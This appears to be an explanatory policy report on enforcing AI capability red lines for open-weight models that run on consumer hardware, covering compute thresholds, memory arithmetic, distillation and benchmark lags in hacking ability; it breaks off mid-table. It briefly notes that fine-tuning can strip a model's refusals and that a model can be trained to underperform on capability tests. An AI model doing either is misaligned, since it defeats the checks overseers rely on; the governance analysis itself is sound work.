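# Enforcing AI capability red lines when the models run on consumer hardware

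## Capability red lines, open weights and consumer hardware

A capability red line is a level of dangerous ability that an AI model should not reach, or be released with, unless stated safeguards are in place. Typical examples are the ability to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon and the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A model whose tested abilities cross such a line is a qualifying model. Companies assume a closed model in most of the red lines they have written since 2023. Users can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and the operator of those servers can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible.

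Developers publish many capable models as files, which anyone with a large enough computer can download and run at home, unobserved. How much of a red line still holds after the download depends on what the files contain, how much memory they need, and which rules can still be enforced against someone.

### How developers and laboratories draw the lines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help is measured against what the same person could do with the tools of 2021, and this kind of difference is called uplift. OpenAI commits to having strong safeguards against misuse before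 it deploys a High model outside the company. A model reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can do all the engineering itself once connected to laboratory equipment. At that level, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has determined what safeguards would be adequate.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring, restricted network access and stronger protection of the model's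 files. Applying the threshold therefore required OpenAI to make a judgement under uncertainty and act on it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this type. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour, but they differ on where to set the thresholds and what should happen when a model reaches them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold, close to OpenAI's High, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The protections Anthropic attaches to it all depend on the company controlling every copy of the model, and they include classifiers that screen for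 dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, continual searching for ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, plots AI capability against safety and argues that the two should advance together along the 45-degree diagonal. Red lines mark the region where capability is so far ahead of safety that the result could be irreversible catastrophe. The paper takes its specific red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and they cover autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The paper also sets an earlier yellow line as a warning that a model is approaching a red line.

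The laboratory turned this into a testing scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Below the yellow line, a model is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it routinely but must keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, development or deployment stops until the risk comes down. None of the 18 models the laboratory tested up to July 2025 crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking. But in August 2026 the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on a separate risk monitor run by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

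OpenAI's High functions like the yellow line, in that the release goes ahead with controls around it. Open release causes the most trouble at this middle level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, adapts the Shanghai zones to downloadable models. It puts a model in the green zone only if the risk stays acceptable even when someone has deliberately removed the safeguards. For yellow-zone models it recommends staged or restricted access, because the usual controls (identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, oversight of deployment) stop working once the files are public. It also argues that the same measured ability should count as more dangerous in a downloadable model than in a closed one, so the line should be lower for downloadable models.

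A capability red line applies to the model itself, whereas a ban on a harmful use applies to what people do, whatever tool they use. The two are easy to confuse because the campaign for international red lines described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers applications and behaviours as well as capabilities. A use ban is broken only when someone does what it prohibits. A developer can breach a capability red line by releasing a qualifying model without the required safeguards, even if nobody misuses it, and the only way to find out is to test the model. Licence terms are use bans, and they are hard to enforce against someone who already has the files. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's downloadable models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

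### What a download contains

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well, and it is the expensive part of making a model. Anyone who has the finished numbers and some standard software has the model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Özcan and colleagues object that most developers withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for red lines, because the weights are enough to use and change the model.

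The cheapest way to change an open-weight model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. The same procedure can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Once a competent team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the modified model, ordinary users can download it without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

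In distillation, a developer trains a new, much smaller model on the outputs of a strong one, which passes on part of the strong model's ability. Quantization keeps the same model but stores each parameter less precisely. Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually lowers quality somewhat.

### How much memory a model needs

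To run at a useful speed, a model has to sit in fast memory, either the graphics card's own or the memory that a laptop's processor and graphics share. Since a byte is 8 bits, the requirement follows from one line of arithmetic:

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Consumer hardware here means a laptop, a desktop or a single gaming card that a private person can buy. The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, and a good laptop has about as much. A few very expensive desktops have far more, so the category has no sharp upper limit. A model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 × 16 ÷ 8 = 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for any gaming card. Quantized to 4 bits, it needs 15 gigabytes, so it fits on the best gaming cards and good laptops with room left for the text it is working on, which takes up more memory as it gets longer.

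Most of the largest open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of many sub-networks, called "experts", and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This greatly reduces computation but doesn't reduce memory use in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must be readily accessible. Speed therefore depends mostly on the number of active parameters (those used for each token), while memory use depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

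A model's total and active parameter counts can be far apart. According to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits it needs about 377 gigabytes, whereas the active count alone would suggest 20, which would fit a gaming card. The table applies the formula to GLM-5.3 and to four older models that the Shanghai laboratory tested for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, either in its 2025 report or in the update by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026).

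| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Memory at 16 bits (GB) | Memory at 4 bits (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 27 | 54 | 14 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80 | 13 | 160 | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 470 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 | 37 | 1,370 | 343 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 1,506 | 377 |

Only Google DeepMind's Gemma fits on a single gaming card. The largest open models can be too large even for well-equipped institutions to run on their own hardware. For its 2025 tests, the Shanghai laboratory ran most of the open models on its own eight data-centre processors but used vendors' servers for DeepSeek's models and the largest of Meta's.

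In principle, a user could keep GLM-5.3 on a laptop's disk and load experts only as they are needed. At 4 bits, the active parameters come to 20 gigabytes per token, and a fast consumer drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second, so each token would take about two seconds. On one of Z.ai's own coding benchmarks, the model produced roughly 75,000 tokens per task, which would take about 42 hours at that speed. Clever caching would shorten the wait, but the setup would still be a long way from a usable hacking assistant.

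The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are too large for a laptop. GLM-5.3 tied for first among open-weight models on a composite benchmark index when it came out, and even the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and needs 160 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

### Five points where a rule can act

A rule to enforce a red line can apply when a developer trains the model, when the developer releases it, when others distribute the files, when somebody runs it, or when somebody commits the harmful act. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the International AI Safety Report's scheme as four layers: training, deployment, post-deployment monitoring and societal resilience. Deployment is worth splitting into release and running because an owner's control of the machine affects the two very differently.

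At the training stage, a government can attach duties to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a set amount called a compute threshold. A developer can also keep hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available because no later user can reactivate something the model never learned, though a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt. Whatever effect these measures have remains after the model is downloaded, but whoever downloads the model can then do a small amount of further training, called fine-tuning.

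The time to test a model against a capability red line and decide who gets it is at release. Z.ai, for instance, held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while outside security partners examined the model. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once they are released.

People mostly download open weights from a few hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, which can ask users to identify themselves, attach warnings or take a file down. These sites are also the natural place for downstream monitoring, which means watching for copies, modified versions and misuse after release. But this control weakens with each copy. A 15-gigabyte file fits on a cheap memory stick, and deleting it from a site doesn't remove the copies already on people's disks.

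With a closed model, much of the daily enforcement happens while the model is running. The operator can filter requests, keep logs, suspend accounts and repair a safeguard for every user at once. None of this is possible when the model runs on a machine the user owns. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, which may stop accidents and casual misuse, but the owner can switch it off. Some oversight remains on a rented machine, because the cloud company at least knows who is paying. Few people currently own the hardware for a 377-gigabyte model, so most who want to run one have to go through a company that a government can regulate.

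Laws against harmful acts can be enforced no matter who owns the computer. Police can investigate an intrusion, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not a model was involved. These measures enforce a ban on harmful use, but they apply after someone has begun to do harm, and they do not limit what the model can do.

Private ownership of the machine removes one of the five enforcement points and weakens another. Most enforcement therefore has to happen during training and release, before the user gets the model.

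Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. That holds only while dangerous capabilities require a model of that size. Quantization alone will not make such large models fit on consumer hardware. Fitting GLM-5.3 onto a 24-gigabyte card, for example, would require storing each parameter in about a quarter of a bit. A laptop model with dangerous capabilities would be a different and much smaller model, distilled from a large one or simply trained better, perhaps by a developer with no connection to the original. Training it would probably also take far fewer arithmetic operations, which are what a compute threshold measures.

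## Calculating which models the compute thresholds catch

The US federal government, the EU, California and New York have all used training compute to decide which AI developers owe special safety duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends that choice. Developers can estimate training compute before a large run starts, because such runs cost millions of dollars and developers budget for them in advance. Regulators can therefore require precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, while the model is still in training. A cloud company can check the developer's estimate against its own records without seeing the developer's data or code. Tests of dangerous capabilities can't begin until there is a model to test. They also cost far more, and a developer can game them by training the model to do badly.

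Training compute also tracked capability. Research on "scaling laws" found that models trained with more operations get predictably better at predicting text, and models that predict text better mostly do better at useful tasks. Compute was also an attractive measure because large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assume, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and a run of 10^26 about $70 million.

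### The estimate

A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. For such models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

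A dense model with 30 billion parameters fits on a good gaming card at 4 bits. Its developer could realistically train it on 36 trillion tokens, since the Commission's annex includes two small language models trained on that many.

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The result is about two-thirds of the EU's line of 10^25 and 15 times below the 10^26 that American lawmakers chose.

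The estimate is much lower for a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's general rule multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so only the active parameters count. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, comes to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, but its weights still take up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no law specified how to count the experts, and recommended counting all the training operations. This gives the same result as the Commission's rule, because an expert that is idle for a token performs no operations on it.

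| Model, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | Parameters used per token (billions) | Memory at 4 bits (GB) | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 0.6 billion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Mixture of experts, 30 billion | 3 | 15 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| Dense, 30 billion | 30 | 15 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 65% | 6.5% |
| Mixture of experts the size of GLM-5.3 | 40 | 377 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 86% | 8.6% |
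| Dense, 46 billion | 46 | 23 | 9.9 × 10^24 | 99% | 9.9% |

Trained on this much data, a dense model reaches the European threshold at about 46 billion parameters, which is also about the most that a 24-gigabyte card can hold. This is a coincidence, but it means that almost any model that fits on such a card can stay under the threshold. The American threshold is ten times as high. To reach it, the developer of the 30-billion-parameter dense model would need to train it on about 560 trillion tokens.

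The formula covers only the first, large training run. Reinforcement learning and other later stages add to the total. The dense 30-billion-parameter example would cross the European threshold if those stages used a little over half as much compute as the first run. For the mixture-of-experts version to cross it, the later stages would have to use more than 14 times as much compute as its first run.

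### The lines in law

| Law | Line (training operations) | Main duties above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report on security, share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
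| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

The lower American threshold for biology was meant to cover small specialist models, but it worked badly. Hooker points out that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without any clear increase in danger. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense. Specialist biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so any useful threshold would cover many laboratories, and there is little evidence that danger in this field grows with compute.

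California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer toward its threshold. Its heaviest duty, publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the dense 30-billion example costs about $4.5 million to train and the mixture-of-experts example about $450,000, so the bill would have covered neither. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

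All these laws depend on developers reporting their own compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud companies' billing records could already help, though they don't cover a developer's own machines or a run split between several providers. Meters built into the chips are still a research project.

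### What the EU does below its line

The AI Act also has a lower tier for "general-purpose" models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Both 30-billion examples belong in this tier, where developers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Only developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must test for dangerous capabilities.

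Developers that release a model as open source have fewer of these duties. A developer that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free, and publishes its weights and architecture, need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still produce the copyright policy and the data summary. A developer loses the exemption if it licenses the model only for research, but not if it verifies users' identities for safety reasons, so it could keep some control over downloads. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

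The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its training compute is below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, weighing criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. As written, this is the only provision in the four laws that could cover a dangerous model that runs on a laptop.

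The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve, but a capability red line stays fixed. Suppose a laptop model in 2028 can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon as well as the best closed models could in 2026. It would cross the red line but be far less capable than the best models of 2028. The Commission would then have to argue from the model's "impact", and Heim and Koessler note that the Act does not define what counts as an equivalent impact.

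Someone who modifies a downloaded model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense 30-billion-parameter example, that threshold would be 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning takes around 1 percent of the original compute in most cases, so a person who strips out the safeguards and uploads the result would stay far below the threshold. The Commission says few modifications currently meet it. However, the one-third figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still argue that a particular upload qualifies. These guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

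The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but that leaves existing downloads in place.

### How capability gets under the line

Distillation is the easiest way to stay under the threshold. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the large one. It does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including any output the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. This adds little to the total. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so generating a trillion tokens with a teacher model that has 40 billion active parameters takes 8 × 10^22 operations, about 1 percent of the compute for the dense 30-billion example. If the developer generated ten times as much and discarded nine-tenths of it, the total would rise to 7.3 × 10^24,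 still under the threshold.

Better algorithms and cleaner data lower the compute needed for a given ability. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists small models among five developments that undermine rules written for huge, trackable training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute-based rules, concedes that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken many of the mechanisms it discusses.

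Hooker's evidence comes from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, where the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24. Llama 3 was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less compute, so comparing models by size can exaggerate how quickly capabilities are falling below a compute threshold.

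Llama 3 is also overtrained, meaning that a small model was given far more data than would make the best use of the compute. A common rule of thumb puts the best use at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a budget just under 10^25 should go to a model of roughly 290 billion parameters, which needs about 145 gigabytes at 4 bits. The same budget can also train the 46-billion-parameter model in the table, which would probably be somewhat weaker but could run on a private person's computer at home. A compute threshold does not distinguish between them, although the smaller model is much harder to control after release.

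A user can also add computation after downloading a model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole threshold approach, because a model trained below the threshold could then match models trained above it. Regulators couldn't easily fix this by counting the added computation, since the total would depend on how each person uses the model. The paper also notes that gains level off unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation well.

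Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites an estimate that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, the dense 30-billion-parameter example would perform like a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above every threshold in the table of laws. Heim and Koessler answer that the same techniques also improve larger models, so the ranking changes little. That doesn't solve the problem for a capability red line, because a model can become dangerous without changing rank.

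Home hardware does limit this route. A gaming card that reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second can run a 15-gigabyte dense model at no more than about 65 tokens a second when it generates one answer at a time. At that speed, a 75,000-token coding task like GLM-5.3's would take about 20 minutes, and 10,000 attempts in a row would take more than four months. Running attempts in parallel would cut that time considerably, and a mixture-of-experts model would be faster still.

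### Lowering the line

Regulators could lower the thresholds to catch any small models that fall below them. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, examined what a lower compute threshold would affect. Puri counts models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as "low-compute".

Puri first collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions, reasoning and instruction-following. At each of a series of dates, Puri took the models that beat a given average score and recorded their 25th-percentile size, meaning a quarter of them were smaller. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other four score levels, which ranged from 30 to 50 percent. The best model on the leaderboard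 scored 52 percent.

The next step was to estimate how much computing power four harmful campaigns would need if small models did the work:

- a phishing campaign that sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees, based on a 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million
- a botnet that posts about 65,000 messages in two weeks, based on one active around the Brexit referendum
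- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images in roughly a month, based on the DeepNude app
- a phone scam in which a cloned voice holds a conversation in real time

Puri measured the individual tasks on an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran simulations that varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and the duration of the campaign. To allow for unknowns, Puri extended the range of results tenfold in both directions. A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could supply the compute for a large part of the range for every campaign. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

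For comparison, Puri estimated the computation needed for five legitimate jobs: four hours of object recognition in a self-driving car, structure predictions for 559 proteins, a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre, a day of phishing detection at a company of 1,000 people, and the training of one recommendation engine. According to Puri, each needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt much ordinary business and academic work.

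The numbers in the paper don't support "every one". Under Puri's assumptions, generating the botnet's text would take between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. Puri estimates at most 10^14 operations for the call centre and at most 10^15 for the phishing detector, so a limit of 10^16 would allow both. It would still block the protein predictions and the recommendation engine, and probably the self-driving car, so the conclusion holds in a weaker form.

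The finding has limited bearing on capability red lines. Puri measured the computation needed to run models, while the statutory thresholds concern training. Training the dense 30-billion-parameter example takes at least ten million times as many operations as running the botnet. The finding is therefore mainly evidence against metering or restricting chip use, including through export controls. The campaigns involve fraud, sexual extortion and disinformation, and none comes close to a red line for biological weapons or autonomous hacking. Puri also assumes that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the campaigns, and admits that this is not fully proven. The leaderboard data appear to end in spring 2025, and some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

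A lower training threshold has a similar problem, though. One language model in the Commission's annex has only a billion parameters but took 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, the same as the mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Any training threshold that caught the larger model would also catch the smaller one.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Hooker, who headed the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turned this argument into advice for policymakers. Cohere had a stake in the argument because it would have to comply with such rules.

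Scaling laws reliably forecast how well a model will predict text, but policymakers need to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear, and those forecasts have a poor record. Hooker finds no published justification for setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than any other number. A compute threshold also doesn't account for what the developer does with the model, so two models trained with the same compute get the same treatment even if only one has had safety training.

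Hooker would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically. Each year, regulators would rank new models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry them, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent.

Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. They say compute correlates with prediction, prediction with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They think Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose, which is to serve as a first filter that picks out a few models for closer examination with little effort. Capability tests should then determine which safeguards each model needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes the thresholds as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models. The EU Act partly follows this design,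 since a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced.

This is a good answer for models above the line. If the filter picks out a harmless model, testing will show that it is harmless, and the developer will only have done some unnecessary paperwork. But nobody will examine a dangerous model below the line unless they have another reason to. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and suggest that other rules would partly deal with these models. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

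Adjusting the thresholds could easily make them worse at catching small models. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but they also bring more small companies and universities above it, which is a reason to raise it. Ansari reports that other researchers recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. That would keep the focus on frontier models and leave the dense 30-billion-parameter example at one-fifteenth of the threshold in Europe too.

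Hooker's moving threshold also has a weakness, because a percentile compares models with one another, as the EU's "most advanced" standard does. Once a fifth of new models have a dangerous ability, a rule that examines the top tenth must miss at least half of the models that have it. An index built around biological or hacking tests would be better at spotting a small specialist model early, but regulators would need test results for every model before they could rank any, and Puri's leaderboard alone held more than 5,000 models.

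## Benchmark measurements of how fast capabilities reach consumer hardware

Compute thresholds miss almost any model that fits on a gaming card, but this only matters once a model of that size can do something dangerous. New abilities usually appear first in closed models. The capability lag is the time until the same ability appears in an open-weight model or on consumer hardware. An ability reaches consumer hardware in two steps. First, a developer releases an open-weight model with the ability, which may need a data centre to run. Then somebody gets the ability into a model small enough for a gaming card or a laptop.

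There are several recent measurements of the first lag. The main study of the second dates from August 2025.

### From closed models to open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best models of any kind on this index. It repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months.

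For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It treats the open model as level with the leading model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, which is a generous test. If the open model simply had to have the higher score, the lag for 2026 would be six months.

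Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. By the strict test, Kimi had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. By Epoch's looser test, Kimi can also count as matching Gemini 3 Pro if the gap between them is within the margin of error.

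The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is growing. The first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months. Scores also change when Epoch refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the 2025 edition and 147 in the 2026 one. The May figure is also becoming outdated. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in that edition, and by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

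A general index is a weak measure of hacking ability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as exploiting a web application or reverse-engineering a program. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally require more than ten years' experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

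At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could combine such skills. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking.

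AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, and when a run stalls, it is unclear whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of its plan. From both kinds of test, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

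The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. The $2,500 price of a gaming card would pay for about 2,100 network runs with a rented V4-Pro. A criminal therefore has little financial reason to wait for a model that runs at home, but would still value the privacy.

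The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2 independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability level with Claude Opus 4.6. Those are lags of six and four months. CAISI gets them from a statistical model first developed for human exams:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

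CAISI uses all the results together to estimate one ability value for each AI model and one difficulty value for each task, so it can place models on the same scale even if they took partly different tests. On its charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

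The individual scores vary far more than the two averages suggest.

| Benchmark (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025, school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
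| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench, building browser exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 matches the other three models on the science and mathematics tests, but all four score close to full marks, so those tests can no longer separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 gets about half the score of the two strongest models. Z.ai rates GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while PortBench puts it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CTF-Archive and ExploitBench also show wide gaps even though they are public, so test secrecy can't fully explain the differences. Using hard tasks that leave room for improvement probably matters at least as much.

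The newest figure, for GLM-5.3, comes from Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026 and is reported in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the underlying scores. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

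### Why the lags differ

Two narrower studies found lags within the range of the others. One estimated how long hacking tasks take human professionals and put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, according to a copy of the newsletter *Import AI* on 4o4-ai. For the other, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

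| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
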